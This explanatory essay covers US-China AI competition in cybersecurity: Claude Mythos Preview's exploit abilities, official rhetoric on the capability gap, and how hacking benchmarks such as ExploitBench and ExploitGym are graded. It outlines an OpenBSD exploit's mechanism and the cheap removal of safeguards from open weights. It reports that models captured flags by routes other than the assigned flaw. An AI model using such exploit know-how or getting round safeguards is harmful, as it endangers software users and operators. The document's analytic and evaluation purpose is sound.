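# The competition between the United States and China over AI and cybersecurity: how the gap is described, measured and forecast, and what it does to safety work

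## What the two countries are competing over

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, and each government regards their quality as a source of national strength. Observers have long compared the two sides by how well their models write, reason and program. Since April 2026 they have also compared them by hacking ability, meaning how well a model finds flaws in software and turns them into working attacks. This measure became prominent when Anthropic, an American AI company, announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and declined to release it to the public because it was so good at hacking.

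### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are frontier models, but they probably will not be by December 2027.

A model's abilities depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have trillions of them. The developer of an open-weight model, such as the Beijing company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, publishes the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT-6.2, keeps the weights, and users send their requests to its service. Developers sometimes call a model open-weight before they publish its weights. Moonshot did so when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 but promised the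 weights only by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that until then the term "describes an intention".

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that need the model's abilities in those areas for security or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement works only for a closed model, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or account checks and can retrain it to refuse less.

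A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Part of the vulnerability is a missing check: when another computer reports which stretch of data it has received, OpenBSD checks the end of the stretch but not the start. The exploit is a message with a start value about two billion positions away from the real one, which causes an arithmetic error, triggers a second bug and crashes the machine.

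Parity means equal measured ability on a stated test, against a stated model, at a stated date. Many claims of parity leave one of these out. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year. He gave a date but no test, and it is unclear which version of Mythos he meant, since Anthropic has released several. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) includes all three elements when it reports that MiniMax-M4 drew level with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, at 47 points on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

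### Developers and testers

Three American companies lead the field: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. All three keep their strongest models closed.

More companies are competing on the Chinese side. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models, Moonshot makes Kimi, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, when its sudden success wiped about a trillion dollars off the value of American technology shares. MiniMax has had less attention abroad, but currently has the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. 360 comes from computer security and is best known in China for its antivirus software.

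Much of the public evidence about AI models' hacking ability comes from a few testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body, so its comparisons of American and Chinese models come from one of the competitors. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also a government body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Epoch AI, an independent research group, runs its own tests and collects other organisations' results.

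### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a plan to keep it out of general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the plan, under which eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to search for flaws first, because attackers could use the same capability and it expected other developers to have comparable models before long.

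Besides the OpenBSD flaw, the company described a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model linked several vulnerabilities so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

The more telling evidence is how often the model turned vulnerabilities into working exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. They also report that engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a system remotely and had a complete exploit by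 morning. A later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), named this skill as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general progress in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, a company in either country that builds a better programming assistant will also make it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to. Anthropic concluded that the new abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

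UK AISI, an outside evaluator with early access, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a type no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access.

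### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

Many people doubted the announcement, with some reason. Outsiders could not try the model, and Anthropic withheld the details because over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of its findings, which would let it prove later that it had them in April without revealing what they were. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do much the same, as Stephenson Harwood recounts in *That Mythos moment*. A commentator quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the announcement "smells overhyped", since so much depended on test conditions and human help that Anthropic had not made clear. The podcast host Rob Wiblin put the odds at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been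 overstated?*, his response to critics of his alarmed explainer video.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the fullest review of the public evidence, and it considers finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits separately.

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of trend on exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored as well as Mythos Preview, which was true on some tests. Epoch AI found two explanations for this. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and several older tests had become too easy to separate the best models.

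The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was mixed. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that had already been heavily audited and checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI thought the model was better than earlier ones in this area mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

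It concluded that the abilities of the Mythos models "aren't just 'hype'", and that wide access to them would force software makers to repair flaws much faster. The sceptics therefore had a point about discovery but were largely wrong about exploits. Several models could already find many vulnerabilities before April 2026, but Mythos Preview stood out because it wrote exploits reliably, so a Chinese developer would have to show that its model can do the same.

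### Releases since April 2026

The table gives the dates on which developers announced or released some of the main models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google |
| 24 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot |
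| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |
| 2 December | GLM-5.4 | Z.ai |
| 3 December | MiniMax-M4 | MiniMax |

AI companies now announce some models that the public cannot yet use. Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026) reports that Google opened Argon to everyone but gave Carbon first to the US government and a group of trusted defenders. Anthropic had done something similar in April and has since made selective access routine. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

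American models lead by a wide margin. Huxiu reports that on 8 December, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines tests of programming, scientific research and other work. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra had 62. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47, just ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 were fifteenth and sixteenth.

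Which company leads depends on the test. Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh in the week to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The highest-ranked Chinese model was Kimi K3, in 22nd place. Arena's ranking measures general ability rather than hacking ability.

### Countries, companies, and open against closed

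People who talk about "the AI race" may have any of three contests in mind, and the standings differ from one to the next.

In the contest between the two countries, the best American model competes with the best Chinese one, whichever companies made them. A single release can therefore change how people see the contest. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, admirers in Silicon Valley compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* treated the release as evidence of how fast China was catching up. But releases show only what companies have chosen to make public. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good models it hasn't released. American companies also hold models back. For example, Anthropic and some of its partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before its announcement.

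Companies compete for customers, including with rivals from their own country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new top models within ten days in November. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts these three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese companies are ahead by volume of use, at least on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many different models. Of the nine models most used there in the week of 16 to 22 November, the six Chinese ones processed about 111 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and the three American ones 19 trillion, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), a report for a Chinese state outlet. But in the costliest category, writing software, the American model Claude Opus 5.5 took the largest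 share of spending, 22%, followed by the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from the companies that make the models.

The contest between open-weight and closed models is the easiest to mistake for the contest between the two countries, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. But Nvidia, an American company, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and some Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed to earn money from them, according to ChinaTalk.

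UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That estimate concerns this contest. Clark explains in *Import AI 465* that the figure matters whichever country a model comes from, because most AI policy assumes a small number of companies that can monitor and restrict what their users do, and nobody can do that for a model people run on their own machines. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but that doesn't affect the technical point. The figure doesn't measure how far China is behind the United States. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept their next models closed, open-weight models would probably fall further behind, but the gap between the two countries would stay the same.

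## How the American and Chinese governments describe the competition

Officials in both countries usually bring up the capability gap, the difference in ability between the best American and Chinese models, to argue for a policy. They pick a fact about what a model can do, infer a danger from it, and present a policy as the way to avoid that danger. They have a choice at each step, since one fact can suggest several dangers and several policies can address each danger.

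On 17 July 2026, the day after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks, an AI investor who advises President Trump on technology, pointed out that the model had come first in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). He took the result as a warning that America could lose the AI race, and he argued for light regulation. He objected to bans on new data centres and to a proposal that federal agencies approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

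Six days later, just after CAISI and UK AISI reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, Sacks emphasized the American lead instead. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), he wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead, and further ahead if one counted those still in the laboratories. He again favored light regulation. He thought Trump's approach was working and the United States would keep winning unless it sabotaged itself with unnecessary rules.

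Both can be true, since a model may be excellent at building web pages and much weaker at writing exploits. Sacks was also consistent about regulation. He believes that light rules produced the American lead and that heavy ones would lose it. But he recommended the same policy when China looked level and when it looked well behind, so the size of the gap did little to support that policy. Readers can test such statements by asking whether the speaker would recommend something else if the gap were larger or smaller.

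### American statements: ahead, or losing the lead

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan compared the competition to the space race and warned that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. It therefore called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of export controls on chips. The same argument would apply to almost any gap between the two countries, because a country in a race has reason to hurry whether it leads by a year or a week.

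The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Department of Commerce, which oversees CAISI, had already told it to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards" and to guard against foreign regulation of American technology.

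In September 2025, after CAISI had tested three models from DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the results as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He said this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He generalized from one Chinese company to all foreign AI, and a model's weakness alone doesn't make it dangerous to its users. CAISI had better evidence of danger in a separate finding that attackers could more easily hijack software agents built on DeepSeek's models. NIST also reported that downloads of those models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, so many users evidently didn't need the best model available.

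In June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), referring to the time until more capable models arrive, not to the lag between American and Chinese models. The agencies named no country as the threat. They recommended measures that help against any attacker: taking systems offline if they don't need to be online, patching faster, dealing with unsupported software, limiting who can reach critical systems and rehearsing for breaches.

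Axios' *Behind the Curtain* soon tied the warning to the "global AI wars" and cited officials who attributed its urgency partly to the fast progress of Chinese and Japanese models. The article also quoted Trump telling Axios that "we're beating China by a lot".

Officials contradicted one another even more directly over Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Lutnick cited it as evidence that America was ahead, although the testers had used only a small set of tests and called their results preliminary. A day later the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) carried a statement that China "is no longer months behind us in AI development". The committee was describing an exercise in which members of Congress responded to simulated attacks on railways,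 ports and utilities. The administration's account suited an argument for leaving American developers alone, while the committee's suited one for stronger defences.

In a letter released on 29 July, the Republican senator Tom Cotton called the United States the leader in closed models but said "alarming gaps" were opening up (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). He wanted as many American companies and foreign customers as possible to build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) raised a different policy concern in August, complaining to Lutnick that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

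Most of these statements cite being ahead as a reason to keep current policy, and the risk of losing the lead as a reason for new action, such as spending on defence, promoting American models abroad or punishing Chinese companies. Sacks's first post on Kimi K3 is an exception, because he used the fear of losing to argue against new rules.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of large-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The agencies said such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. By this account, Chinese models are close to American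 ones because their makers copy, so the United States can be ahead in research and still be losing its lead in products. To help stop the copying, the agencies asked companies, the government and allied countries to share information about it.

### The House committees' report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made a much longer version of the case in November 2026. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

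In their foreword, the two chairmen compare these models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove than this equipment, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

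They then argue that nobody can still assume Chinese models to be "safely six months behind" in the fields that matter most for national security, above all cybersecurity. They cite a September test in which an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

Taken literally, this example barely supports the claim, because a Chinese model that does in September what an American model did in April is about five months behind, and American companies had released stronger models by then. The word "safely" matters more than the number. Z.ai has published the model's weights, and the chairmen estimate that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, so attackers can use an ability that American companies still restrict.

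The chairmen's other example is a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The danger in such a case depends on what attackers can download and how well their targets are defended, so doubling the best American model's lead would change it little.

The report also blames the Chinese government more directly than the intelligence agencies did. In their September advisory, the agencies accused companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the advisory described the Chinese government as probably aware of the companies' conduct. CyberScoop understood the agencies to mean that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it. Two months later the chairmen, who list the advisory among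 their sources, wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap".

Their recommendations include building an American alternative to China's open-weight models, finding out which models companies are running, and penalizing those who copy. They accuse Beijing of seeking the world's long-term dependence on its technology. Cotton had recommended much the same aim for the United States four months earlier, so they object mainly to China being the country others depend on.

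### Chinese statements: openness, and American models as a threat

China's leaders publicly reject the idea of a race that one country wins. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, opens with that line.

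Xi Jinping's speech follows the same three steps as the American texts. He starts from unequal access, asking how everyone can benefit from AI "when the divide keeps widening" (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). The danger, he says, is a new historical injustice against poorer countries. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he proposed open-source development, a central role for the United Nations and common technical standards. He also called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", an expression Chinese officials often use for American export controls.

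The Chinese government had held this position for at least a year. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the government's plan, which came out three days after the American Action Plan and calls AI "an international public good". The government added an institution in 2026 when, the day before Xi spoke, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, as DW reported.

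Openness also serves China's interests, because its companies lead in open-weight models and a world that treats openness as the norm will see American export controls and closed models as breaches of it. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, reads Beijing's talk of "open source" and "inclusive AI" as an argument for its own vision of global governance. But a week after the speech, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, which would bring China closer to the practice Xi had criticised.

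Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, wrote in a harsher tone. His article appeared on 13 September in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much easier to find vulnerabilities and develop malicious software. He considered this a serious risk to the systems China depends on most.

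Chen's argument mirrors the one in Washington. He fears what American models can already do, while the House chairmen fear that Chinese models have reached the level of Mythos Preview. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen alleged no actual attack. Neither Chen nor the Five Eyes agencies discussed their own side's hacking operations in their warnings.

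Chen listed hacking among six risks but put political security first, by which he meant people using AI to spread rumours and stir up opposition. He also attacked foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and repeated that AI is an international public good. His article therefore supports tight control of AI at home and freer access to technology from abroad. Reports of vulnerabilities had reached record levels by mid-September, but Martin says there had been no comparable rise in cyberattacks.

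Chinese diplomats have mostly responded to specific accusations. When the White House accused Chinese groups of distillation in April, the embassy in Washington called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. We can infer little from this denial of theft about how Beijing judges the gap.

Business executives in China and the United States are not good sources for what their governments believe, though readers outside China can easily mistake a Chinese businessman's words for the government's. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, has called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon", a stronger phrase than anything in Chen's article. His company sells protection against hackers. American executives have commercial interests too, and Axios noted in July that some of them argue against slowing down for fear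 that China will catch up. These interests don't make the executives' claims false, and Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits.

### AI as a danger to both countries

In a different description of the competition, the danger is an attack or accident that neither government wants, because AI models can help any attacker and may act against their operators' wishes. The policy that follows is for the two governments to talk and agree on limits.

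American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no means of checking compliance. It did not require either country to give up a model, a chip or a line of research, which probably made it easier to reach.

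Relations had worsened by the time Trump prepared to meet Xi in Beijing in May 2026. A few weeks before the visit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) said the memo could complicate the trip. By the time of Xi's speech in July, the editors at DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, described "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models".

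Officials on both sides still use some of the same language. Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The day after Chen's article, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its AI governance framework. It treats "loss of control" as a core risk, though Martin notes that the framework is guidance without legal force.

The two governments disagree about some of what these shared words mean. For Chen, a secure AI system is, among other things, one that people cannot use against the Communist Party. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating the party's misleading claims. A general agreement on "safe AI" would have to get around this conflict. A narrower agreement, such as one on keeping dangerous hacking tools from criminals, might avoid it, because both governments have infrastructure to protect. It would still be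 hard to write, since both also have intelligence services that want such tools.

### The "missile gap"

People who distrust talk of an AI race often cite the missile gap, an earlier case in which the United States overestimated a rival's progress. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear weapons. American intelligence analysts projected that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 analysts estimated from satellite photographs that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The Kennedy administration expanded the American arsenal anyway, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

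The comparison only partly fits the AI competition. Analysts in the 1950s had to guess at weapons they couldn't see, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it. Most American officials also say that their country leads and may lose its lead, while Kennedy said that it was falling behind. Analysts still have to guess at models that companies have not released. Sacks counted unreleased American models in his country's favour, and the security expert Alex Stamos has warned that China may have very good ones too, but outsiders can't check either claim.

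American intelligence has also underestimated a rival's progress. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely. Officials who worry that China is closer than it looks can cite that case, and Axios reported in June that Chinese models had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated. The missile gap still shows that a policy can outlast the estimate that justified it. Congress could, for instance, keep a restriction on Chinese models long after tests had shown that the original fear was exaggerated.

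### Critics of race language, and the reply

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is risky even if no race exists. If each side believes that the winner takes everything, it has a reason to cut corners on safety and treat the other as an enemy, and that belief may start a race. They recommended presenting AI as a shared project that could benefit many countries.

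Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years of experience in China, updated the criticism for the Asia Society a few weeks after the Mythos announcement. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues against the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, will gain a lasting and decisive advantage. He sees continuous progress that competitors soon copy, with no finish line. He notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. He also doubts that the best model wins wars, because an army must first test it, certify it and fit it into its operations. American military certification can take more than a year.

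Like the officials he criticises, Graylin moves from a fact to a danger to a policy. He says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls on chips. He warns that the controls are speeding up China's own chip industry, and he wants them narrowed to military uses and the most dangerous weapons. Supporters of the controls can use the same small gap to argue for stricter rules. The figure cannot settle the dispute, which is about what the gap would have been without the controls.

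Graylin also borrows the stag hunt from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the hares are everyday uses of AI. He concludes that the United States is chasing the stag alone while China collects hares. The comparison holds only if neither country can build superintelligence without the other, which his opponents deny. If one country can, cooperation loses much of its appeal to whoever is ahead.

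The American action plan of July 2025 ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so Graylin is wrong that neither country's plan from that month mentions the other.

Graylin is more persuasive about the Chinese companies, which he describes as fierce competitors with their own reasons to publish model weights. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud service, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. The House committees instead call open publication a deliberate national strategy, and cite an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Both accounts can be true if the companies began publishing weights for business reasons and the state adopted the practice once it worked. In that case Beijing could also end it, and Graylin accepts that the state can direct these companies when it sees a critical national interest.

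Hawks reply that changing the vocabulary would not end the competition. The House chairmen cite the case of Huawei, where "the warning came early" but the response came years later, at great cost. Sacks wrote that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

A hard line also does not require exaggerating China's progress, since someone who believes that the United States is comfortably ahead can still want to protect the lead. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model, but cites the American and British testers' joint assessment in response to Moonshot's claim of near-equality.

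Graylin and the hawks disagree mainly about how long a lead lasts and what its holder can do with it. Graylin accepts that export controls could provide time to prepare if a conflict came, but he thinks any software advantage disappears within weeks or months. The hawks think a few months may be enough to repair the most important systems before an adversary can attack them.

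## How a model's hacking ability is tested

Estimates of the American lead in hacking are based on a few kinds of test. In most of them, the tester puts the model in an isolated computer system, gives it a goal and lets it run commands, read the results and try again until it succeeds or reaches a limit on time, commands or tokens. A program usually then checks the outcome, so a model gets no credit for a convincing description of an attack that doesn't work.

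The tests differ mainly in how much of an attack they cover. The easiest involve a single skill, and the hardest require the model to take over a whole network.

### Short skill tasks

Many short tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which human hackers also use for practice and competition. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness. The model gets access to the system and must find the weakness, exploit it and hand in the flag. It earns full credit for the correct flag and none otherwise.

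UK AISI has 96 short tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them, to allow comparison with older results. Eighteen are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. The tasks cover cryptography, web applications, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each model made five attempts at each task, and its score was its average success rate. CAISI has its own capture-the-flag set, CTF-Archive-Diamond.

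The set has only eight expert tasks, so a model that learned to solve one more of them consistently would gain 12.5 percentage points at that level. Short tasks also can't show whether a model can combine its skills in a long attack.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Three larger tests use real vulnerabilities that software makers have already fixed. The tester gives the model the old version of the program, usually with a description of the vulnerability, so these tests mostly don't measure how well the model finds unknown ones.

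*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the model receives the unrepaired code and a description of the flaw, and must write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program on this input. If only the unrepaired version crashes, the model has probably found the right flaw.

Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that making a program crash is a low bar, because automated tools can do it without AI. Turning a crash into control of a machine takes different skills, so their test records how far a model gets after the crash.

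ExploitBench tests a model on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the code that fixes it. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action.

The grader checks 16 milestones in five tiers:

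| Tier, from easiest to hardest | What the model must demonstrate |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Its input reaches the faulty code |
| Triggering | The old version misbehaves and the repaired one doesn't |
| Control inside the engine | It can manipulate memory within V8's protective sandbox |
| Control outside the engine | It can do so beyond the sandbox |
| Takeover | It can redirect the program and run code of its own choice |

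The grading program sets new random secrets in each of three rounds and gives credit only for a method that works in all three. A model therefore can't pass by copying a value that worked once. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on such fixed values, and none earned credit.

The choice of tier changes how large a lead looks. Mythos Preview reached the triggering tier on 37 of the 41 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 27. In the same setup, Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to run code of its choice, while GPT-5.5 used none. A test that only checked for crashes would have made the two models look fairly close.

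An overall ExploitBench percentage can also mislead, because it includes partial credit. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, although it didn't complete any exploits.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 cases, of which 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. It starts where CyberGym ends, by giving the model an input that already triggers the flaw, and it withholds the repair. The model must use the flaw to run code with privileges it shouldn't have, and so retrieve a protected flag. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the first one used the assigned flaw.

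The judge matters because the models often found another way in. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags within two hours per case, but only 157 through the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 120 of them through the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview led by 37 under the official rule, which counts only flags captured through the assigned flaw, but by only 16 in all flags captured. The official rule suits a company assessing how serious a particular flaw is, but someone worried about attackers would reasonably count every flag.

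The conditions weren't quite equal either. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and only one judge, based on Claude Opus 4.6, checked its results. In a comparison with human reviewers, that judge wrongly passed two of 58 attempts. These differences are probably too small to explain the whole lead, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of a few points.

Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences for ExploitGym's main test. When they reran each model's successful cases with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120. ExploitBench keeps V8's defences on throughout, so a success there is stronger evidence of hacking ability than a success in ExploitGym's main test.

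### A worked example: "The Last Ones"

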